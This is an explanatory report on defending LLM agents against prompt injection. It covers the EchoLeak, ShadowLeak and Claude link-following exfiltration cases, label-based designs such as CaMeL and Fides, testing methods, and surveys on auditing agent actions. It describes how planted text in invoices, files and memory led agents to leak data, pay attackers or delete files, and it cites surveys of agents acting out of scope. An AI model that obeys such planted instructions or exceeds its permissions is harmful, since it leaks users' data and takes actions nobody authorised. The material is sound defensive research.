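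Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published the flaw, and customers did not have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. EchoLeak is evidence that a real product could leak data, although Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

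The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The outgoing request in that case came from the service's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could have missed it.

### Two design rules

Developers can check a design for this danger before they build it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot had all three, and EchoLeak would have failed if any one had been missing.

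Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is similar but broader. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three abilities: to process untrustworthy inputs, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change something or communicate externally. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

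| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' invoices and internal records, and email anyone | Forbids it | Requires supervision |
| Read suppliers' invoices and internal records, and order payments that carry no message | Allows it | Requires supervision |
| Read suppliers' invoices but nothing sensitive, and email anyone | Allows it | Allows it |
| Read only records that the company's staff wrote, and email anyone | Allows it | Allows it |

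The second agent can't send data out, but an invoice could still lead it to pay the wrong person, a risk that only Meta's rule addresses. Both rules permit the third agent, although a stranger's text could make it send abusive emails in the company's name. They also permit the fourth, which could quote a rival's prices by mistake, without an attacker. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) marks every combination of two properties as "Safe". That overstates the protection, and Meta claims only that its rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection.

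Meta presents its rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, and models are getting closer to that. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode where a classifier approves the agent's actions. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same mode that he says works 80 per cent of the time. In his attack, the model ran harmful code because it trusted files it had downloaded. As Willison acknowledges, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's test, because the model never obeyed a planted instruction. Limits on what the agent can reach and where it can send data help against both kinds of attack.

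Ana's assistant needs all three properties for its main job, so under either rule a person would have to approve many of its actions. Both rules apply to everything an agent might do, rather than to what it does in a given case, so they treat an email that quotes a supplier's own invoice the same as one that quotes a rival's.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control makes that distinction by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as programs copy and combine it. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the confidentiality label as a set of permitted readers, R. If a program combines x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

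R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The result is trusted only if both x and y are. Before a tool call, ordinary code can then require trusted data for any action with serious consequences and allow a message to go out only if all its recipients belong to R.

Suppose a supplier's invoice gives a new bank account number, and the assistant uses the invoice and the company's private notes on that supplier to draft a change of bank details.

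| Data | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice | The clerks and the supplier | No |
| Company's notes on the supplier | The clerks | Yes |
| Proposed change, drafted from both | The clerks | No |

Ana is allowed to see the proposal. The assistant can't email it to the supplier, because the supplier isn't allowed to read the notes, and it can't make the change, because the account number is untrusted. The label doesn't show whether the number is genuine, since an honest supplier's new number gets the same label as a forger's.

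Labels also have to stay attached when the assistant saves its work. In July 2026, Willison reported that Copilot for Word could copy hidden instructions from a source document into the one it was drafting. The new document could then mislead Copilot too. Microsoft had been given 144 days to respond and still had no fix for the whole class of attack. Labelling a draft as untrusted whenever any of its sources is untrusted would at least keep it from passing as the employee's own work.

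A language model makes labels hard to use because nobody can tell which part of its context influenced a given output. A cautious system therefore gives every output the combined label of the whole context. After the assistant reads one invoice, everything it produces is labelled untrusted, including a payment to a different supplier. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark that plants instructions in data. With no attack, an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o completed 98.8 per cent of banking tasks without label checks and 37.5 per cent with them.

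### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps outside data away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, which would handle Ana's request to pay a supplier's latest invoice like this:

1. A planning model receives Ana's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and orders the payment.
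2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. The program passes the invoice to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns the amount and the account number as data.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
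5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Text in the invoice can't add a payment to the plan, because the planning model finished the plan without reading the invoice. The plan may contain branches, and outside data can affect which branch the interpreter follows, but it can't create a new one.

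The text can still make the second model return an attacker's account number, and even a sound plan would then pay the attacker. The tags are there to let the policy prevent this by requiring the account number to come from the company's record of the supplier. The policy can accept an amount from the invoice because the payment service applies Ana's limit anyway.

### Fides hides only what it must

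Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides, a system that plans step by step rather than entirely in advance. Its planning model may read any result that leaves the label of its context unchanged. If a result would make the context less trusted, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. In an inbox, for example, the model might read the dates of emails but not their text.

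A model that needs information from a variable has two options. It can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy may block later actions. Or it can have a second model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Fides labels the answer with its type as well as its source, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text. An attacker who wrote the email could then control only the yes or no, which is too little to carry new instructions.

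Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them. The results so far support the hiding and the label checks, but not the claim that a single untrusted bit is safe.

### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against Fides. With checks, none succeeded against either. The counts exclude cases that AgentDojo misjudged and actions that the policies deliberately allowed, such as posting a Slack message without a link.

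The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair test of whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will choose.

The checks also stopped honest work. This table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

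| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Fides completed only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent, though Costa and colleagues call the loss modest. Their lowest figure, a 6.3 per cent loss with OpenAI's o1, comes from a comparison with the label checks switched off. Better models help, but they cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. With the checks on, replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised Fides's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent, because o1 handled the variables more competently.

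Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. Turning on CaMeL's policies cut the share of completed tasks from 66.7 to 37.5 per cent with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8 to 37.5 per cent with MiMo-v2.5. There are only 16 banking tasks, so each figure could be off by more than 20 points, but the share fell with both models.

The policies had few attacks left to stop. With them off, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs against GPT-5.2 and four in 382 against MiMo, and with them on, none did. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that would never appear in the plan. Making the plan before reading anything defeats those attacks without any labels. On this benchmark, the policies have large drawbacks and add little protection. But an attacker who knew how CaMeL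 works would target the values in a planned payment, and only the policies help against that.

CaMeL is also slow. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), it took significantly longer than defences that filter text or adjust prompts, partly because its programs are longer than an ordinary tool call.

### When the plan depends on the data

Neither system works well when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Costa and colleagues count over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks as needing different actions or answers depending on what the agent finds, compared with 10 per cent or less of the travel and workspace tasks. Many of the banking tasks that Fides failed involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy was meant to prevent.

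When a user asked CaMeL's planning model to follow a file's instructions precisely, the model once wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so that the file's text could trigger any action. The model wrote the program from the user's request alone, but the program let whoever wrote the file control the agent. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policies turned off.

Two systems from 2026 try to find an acceptable plan before giving up. According to Zhou and Zhang, the system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), called Prudentia, shows the planner the policies and labels so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. CaMeLoT adds a check between CaMeL's planning and its first tool call. It translates the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, and a model checker, a program that searches such diagrams, looks for a path that breaks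 a rule. Ana's company could use the rule

Always(bank details changed ⇒ phone call recorded)

If the checker finds a path that changes the details without a recorded call, CaMeLoT prompts the planning model with a description of that path to get a better plan. It assumes loops can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeL's own policies still check facts that emerge only while the plan runs, such as who may read a particular document.

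### Who may relax a label

Suppliers sometimes legitimately change their bank details, so somebody must be able to accept an untrusted account number. This is endorsement, which lets untrusted data influence a protected decision. Declassification releases restricted data to someone who could not otherwise read it. Both are exceptions to the restrictions set by the labels, and the person or program that grants them must have the authority to do so.

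Zhou and Zhang distinguish this authority from information. In their example, an agent may send a report to a partner's contact. The agent uses a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice, a choice the user had already permitted. If a document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would be a new disclosure. Even if the document is relevant and correct, its author has no authority to add a recipient.

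This limits what a system should do with restricted answers. A yes or no answer to "Is this draft approved for release?" carries at most one bit of information, but a yes could release the whole draft. The system must therefore check both how much information the answer can carry and whether its source has the authority to approve a release. Users can give such authority in advance, for example by allowing an agent to follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

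Garby and colleagues tested letting a model grant the exceptions. In their agent, Randori, the planning model can mark certain data for endorsement while it writes the plan, before it has read anything from outside. Without endorsement, Randori completed 62.5 per cent of banking tasks instead of 75 per cent with one model, and 54.2 per cent instead of 64.6 per cent with another.

Only two of 1,296 attacked runs were compromised, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori endorsed the contents and paid. Without endorsement, it would have refused the forged request, but also every legitimate one.

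The same could happen with Ana's invoice. Her company's rule about phoning the supplier is a better form of endorsement than a model's decision because it uses a source the invoice's author doesn't control. Once a clerk has recorded the call, the payment system can treat that account number as trusted for that supplier. The rest of the invoice stays untrusted, and nobody gains permission to show the supplier the company's notes.

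### What has been proved

According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its creators called a formal treatment a crucial next step. Garby and colleagues found gaps of the kind a proof would have exposed. CaMeL updated a variable's label only on the branch the program followed, so the absence of a change could reveal a secret. The loop that retried failed plans ran outside the label tracking, so each refusal could leak a little information, and these leaks could add up.

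Costa and colleagues show that label tracking like that in Fides can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that a program never copies secret data directly into something an outsider can observe. The secret may still affect which tools the agent calls, and the analysis leaves out clues such as response times. It also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input. Costa and colleagues chose this property because a stronger one would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

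LLMbda, the language in which Garby and colleagues wrote Randori, has the stronger property, called noninterference. Suppose an agent runs twice, with payroll records that differ between the runs and everything else the same. For an observer who may not read payroll, let μ and ν give the probability of each visible result in the two runs. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish or may stop when it breaks a policy. The theorem states that there is a single set of probabilities ω such that

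μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and Σω ≤ 1

If both runs always finish, μ and ν must both equal ω, so the observer learns nothing about payroll. Otherwise, if d₁ and d₂ are the chances that each run doesn't finish, then

½ Σ|μ − ν| ≤ ½ (d₁ + d₂)

The observer can therefore learn only from whether a run finishes. A second theorem states that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies.

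Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and the interpreter they analysed is the one that calls the model. Michael and Roesner found less assurance than this in all 21 permission systems they reviewed. The guarantee also covers programs that the model writes while it works, even if an attacker has taken over the model. But developers must label every source correctly and put a check in every tool that can do harm. The theory treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, even though a real payment service is external software.

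### One agent instructing another

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated them. The user asked them to send a summary to a colleague. Planted text in the database did not affect the first agent's plan or the coordinator's, but the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, based its plan on it, and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague.

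Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is almost unavoidable if each agent is protected only on its own and any tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Because CaMeL in each agent already stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark, the main evidence for multi-CaMeL is the proof and the demonstration. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

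### Influence that labels don't record

An attack can do harm without breaking the rules on where data goes. A planted sentence can make the second model in CaMeL or Fides return an empty or slanted summary, which the agent will then deliver to the right person. The labels correctly mark the summary as untrusted, but the reader can't tell from them what is missing.

Incorrect labels also make a system seem safer than it is. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction descriptions, but GPT-4o still changed the password based on a large transaction amount. The policy allowed this because the amount was labeled as trusted, even though anyone who sends money to a real bank account chooses the amount.

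An agent can reveal a secret through its choices, much as row counts revealed hidden email addresses. To prevent leaks, Anthropic let Claude's tool for reading web pages visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so the model couldn't write private data into an address of its own. But the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched, and an attacker could have written those pages. The links Claude chose to follow could then spell out private data to the attacker. In a demonstration that Willison described in July 2026, Ayush Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

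## Testing whether the enforcement holds

Before launch, a company can look for gaps like the one in Anthropic's web-page tool by assuming that the model will issue any tool call it can express.

### Replacing the model with a script

Testers write down the effects that must never happen, such as Ana reading payroll. They make a copy of the system with invented records and the same permissions as the real one. Then they replace the model with a script that runs in Ana's session and issues calls the model could make, including the worst ones they can think of. If a forbidden effect occurs on the copy, the real system avoids it only as long as the model doesn't make the calls that caused it.

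A test at Ana's company might produce these results.

| Scripted call in Ana's session | What happens on the copy | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payroll file | The database refuses | The check stops this call |
| Pay a verified supplier €50,000 | The payment service refuses | The check stops this call |
| Send two payments of €3,000 at once | Both go through | The service doesn't reserve money before paying |
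| Pay €4,000 to a verified supplier Ana never mentioned | The payment goes through | The terms of her grant don't reach the payment service |
| Email one supplier's prices to another | The email goes out | No rule links the data to its permitted readers |

The company can then close each gap or accept it. It might accept the €4,000 payment, which is within Ana's daily limit, but not the €6,000 total.

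Mellafe Zuvic used a single prepared call in this way to compare LangChain with ScopeGate. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agents' permission rules and aims to block forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them". A script can test this directly by issuing a forbidden call, which a well-trained model might never propose.

Some harm remains possible even when every check works. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that confined file deletions to the area named in a signed permission. No file outside that area was deleted. But a program with a valid permission got files inside the area deleted in 31 of 42 attempts. The monitor allowed these deletions because the permission covered those files.

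A script tests only the calls its author thought of, and a mock payment service may behave differently from the real one. The script also can't show how often a model would make a bad call, or whether the assistant can still do its job with the checks in place.

### Measuring a real model

Answering those questions requires a real model. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which presents another system for checking tool calls, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases. It ran each model with and without the checks, changing nothing else. The paper reports completed tasks, with and without an attack, as well as successful attacks, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing.

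These measurements can still miss permissions that nobody used. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend examining both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects remain enabled. If the assistant's account can read payroll but the model never tries to, a thousand runs will look as safe as if payroll were blocked. Timeouts and simultaneous requests expose faults in a shared limit but tend not to occur in successful runs, so Zhou and Zhang suggest test environments that cause them deliberately.

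The measured rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In Leong's main experiments, an agent managed files, and its memory held a record with a false claim of authority to order a deletion. With one fixed wording, vulnerable models issued the delete call in 40 to 100 per cent of trials. In a test of 15 models with other wordings and an explicit ban on deletion, the rate was 1.76 per cent. Neither figure can be used to predict the rate at Ana's company.

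If the company switches to a new model, it has to measure again. The scripted test stays valid if the new model has the same tools, but the company should repeat it whenever a tool, credential or rule changes.

### Scoring from logs

An agent's final answer is poor evidence of what the agent did. An agent can politely refuse a request after a premature read, the most common violation in DeputyBench. An answer can also leave out protected data that reached the model, as happened in the test of Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement.

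Searching the text for keywords is no more reliable. An earlier version of Leong's paper used this method to count how often models recognised the false claim of authority. It flagged 98.7 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's responses, but two blind judges found recognition in at most one of 150. Most of the matches were negated phrases, which meant the opposite. Leong has withdrawn the original interpretation.

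Testers should instead score three kinds of effect from records that the agent doesn't write.

| Effect | Where to find it | What the final answer might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The database's log and a record of what entered the context | A payroll record that the model read but never mentioned |
| Changes | The state of the company's records before and after the run | A second payment, sent because the first seemed to have failed |
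| Outgoing data | The mail server's log and the network log | A rival's prices in an email that the answer only describes as sent |

Even with a complete log, the result depends on what the tester counts. Leong analysed 14,294 trials across 29 model endpoints. Under the rule chosen before the trials, a deletion counted if the path in the call included the protected folder's path, and the average rate was 1.21 per cent. This rule missed calls that deleted its parent folder, which destroys the same files. Counting those calls raised the rate to 12.9 per cent, and counting every delete call raised it to 20.2 per cent.

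Leong chose the 12.9 per cent rule after seeing the data, which usually makes a result less trustworthy. However, the new rule describes the damage better than the original one. A tester with a working copy of the system can avoid the problem by checking whether the protected files still exist.

Published "attack success rates" also differ in what they count. Mellafe Zuvic counts attempts at a forbidden action, while *AGENTCAP* counts only completed actions. In one of Mellafe Zuvic's payment tests, two models attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. The attack success rate is 100 per cent by the first definition and zero by the second. A test report should give both numbers to show how often the model attempts forbidden actions and how often the system lets it complete them.

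### What a run of zeros can show

ScopeGate let through none of 48 prepared attempts. If each attempt independently had a chance p of getting through, the chance of no bypass in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With no bypasses in 48 attempts, the upper limit p on the true bypass rate is about 6 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, all 48 attempts would fail less than one time in twenty. Mellafe Zuvic also let another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling it each time why its call had failed. Of its 40 calls, 29 were unauthorised, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. None of the unauthorised calls succeeded, which gives a limit of about 10 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts without a bypass.

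Even these limits are too generous to ScopeGate, because the formula requires independent attempts that represent the attacks the system will face. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the 48 cases, and many vary the same few ideas, such as an altered account name or an unusual amount. If the software refuses one altered name, it will probably refuse the next. In the 40-round run, each attempt built on the previous refusals, so the run is closer to one trial of one attacker than to 29 independent trials. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the zeros apply only to these cases, this attacker and this number of rounds.

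Tests on real models have the same problem. Leong's trials on the same model tend to give similar results, and allowing for this made the confidence interval around the 1.21 per cent figure 4.5 times wider. The 14,294 trials were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones.

A failure rate is the wrong measure for a deterministic check, because repeating the same call gives the same result. ScopeGate's NaN error would have let through every payment with an amount of NaN, and one well-chosen test case exposed it. A reviewer should therefore ask which kinds of call and which paths the testers covered.

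Leong describes the monitor's 1,350 trials, none of which led to a deletion outside the permitted area, as a test of correctness and not an estimate of resistance to attackers. Of those trials, 750 tested only whether the monitor rejected forged or altered records, and ended before any model ran. The 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted area were more informative. In 34 of them, a link made an outside file appear to be inside, and a check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed the deletion.

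A proof can cover calls that no tester thought of. *Agenra* checks calls with a core program whose functions have proofs in Lean, the proof checker that Garby and colleagues used. But the developer still has to describe each tool's effects correctly, protect the monitor from changes and ensure that only authorised people can issue approvals. The proofs assume that all of this has been done, so testers should concentrate on checking it.

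### Before accepting a system

A reviewer can ask the builders for five things. Each failure leaves a different trace in the logs.

| What to ask for | How a failure shows in the logs |
|---|---|
| A map of every path to each protected resource | The service recorded an operation for which the check recorded no decision |
| Refusal when a component fails | An operation went ahead after the check reported an error or stopped responding |
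| The same requests from two users with different rights | Both requests reached the service under one name, or one user received the other's records |
| Requests after somebody withdraws a permission | A read or payment that began after the withdrawal still relied on the old grant |
| A count of legitimate work that the checks block | The check refused a call that the written rules permit |

The map should start from the resource and list every credential that can reach it, including those used by older programs, built-in tools and scheduled jobs. Requests that bypass the check don't appear in its log, so the reviewer has to compare that log with the service's. This is much easier if both logs record the same identifier for each request.

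Builders can test failures by switching off each component in turn and watching what happens to the others. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a gateway where a deny rule has no effect if the software can't evaluate it. This can happen when the rule depends on the full text of a request that is too long for the gateway to hold. A rule such as "deny payments above €5,000" could then let a payment through because the gateway never found the amount. If a request must be blocked when a rule can't be evaluated, the gateway's documentation recommends writing the rule to state what to allow or require. With the rule "allow payments of up to €5,000", the gateway would refuse the same payment.

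The two users could be Ana and the payroll officer. Testers should run their requests in both orders, because a stored answer or a reused database connection can give the second user the first user's access. A test that uses only an administrator's account would miss this, since the administrator is allowed to see everything.

To check how the system handles withdrawn permissions, testers should remove Ana's grant before a read, after a read and while a payment is pending. The last test is most useful with a simulated timeout. The log should then show that the assistant made no further attempt and that the €1,200 stayed reserved until the payment service reported the outcome.

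Blocked work is the hardest of the five to measure, because a mistaken refusal looks the same in the log as a correct one. Testers must therefore decide in advance which tasks the rules permit. Zhou and Zhang recommend scoring with separately written rules that describe permitted effects rather than a single plan, so that an agent doesn't lose marks for taking another acceptable route. If testers score with the policy file that the system enforces, they will miss any mistake in that file.

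Published tests often include few legitimate requests. ScopeGate refused none of ten. Even if those ten were independent and typical, that result would be compatible with wrongly blocking up to 26 per cent of ordinary calls. *AGENTCAP* also used the benchmark InjecAgent and had to construct 51 attack-free cases for it from only 17 different user tasks. The payment records of Ana's company are a better source because they contain months of requests that clerks handled correctly.

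### How organisations audit and approve agent actions

Surveys suggest that many organisations don't have the logs these tests need. Several of the surveys come from companies that sell security products, and their results depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for Cequence Security. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey from the security company Illumio. The security company Netskope supported Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026).

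| Source | Sponsor | Who answered | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mascellino | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | Can you easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days? | 46% could not |
| Zorz | Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Can you see and audit every action an agent takes? | 49% could |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Netskope | 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals | Can you prevent a risky action by an agent before it happens? | 9% could, 24% could for some actions, 35% would find it only in the logs, 32% had no visibility |

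In the Illumio survey, 84 per cent of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49 per cent could audit every action. Salt Security, which also sells security products, applied a stricter test in its own survey. Only 15.7 per cent of respondents could reconstruct within minutes everything an agent had done the day before, and 64.5 per cent would need hours or days.

Some headlines overstate the survey answers. Cybersecurity Insiders write that 91 per cent of organisations learn what an agent did only after it has acted, but that figure includes the 24 per cent who can block some actions in advance, and the sample includes organisations that ban agents. Salt Security asked whether an agent had done something the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize", which could include a harmless surprise. It reports that half had experienced this, but Radar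 Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) describes the same group as those who reported or only suspected it.

Human approval seems to be getting less common. In the Illumio survey, 70 per cent let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. More than half said that their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The question covered chatbots and predictive software as well as agents, and the answers were managers' beliefs about their own teams.

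In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38 per cent of respondents said that when an agent exceeds its scope, the action requires human approval. Another 24 per cent said that it must be logged, and only 11 per cent block it automatically. Of the respondents, 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents, so old credentials may often remain valid after the work they were issued for has ended.

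In a Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 31 per cent of respondents said they enforce their AI security policies mainly through written rules that depend on users' compliance, and 23 per cent said they rely mainly on real-time blocking. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of Illumio's respondents thought limiting AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, but only 25 per cent named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

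*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey that is easier to check, because Zeltser and a colleague, Sounil Yu, published the questions and data. More than 300 security professionals answered. Dedicated controls were least common for the identities agents use, the data they work from and the software that connects them to tools. Respondents most often relied on general security tools they already owned, so areas without dedicated controls may still have had some protection.

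The EMA survey gives the clearest reason to run a test rather than accept such answers. In it, 94 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 per cent said they gave agents the least access necessary, and 34.2 per cent checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted. A reviewer can turn EMA's audit question into a test by picking one agent and asking to see everything it did in the past 30 days.
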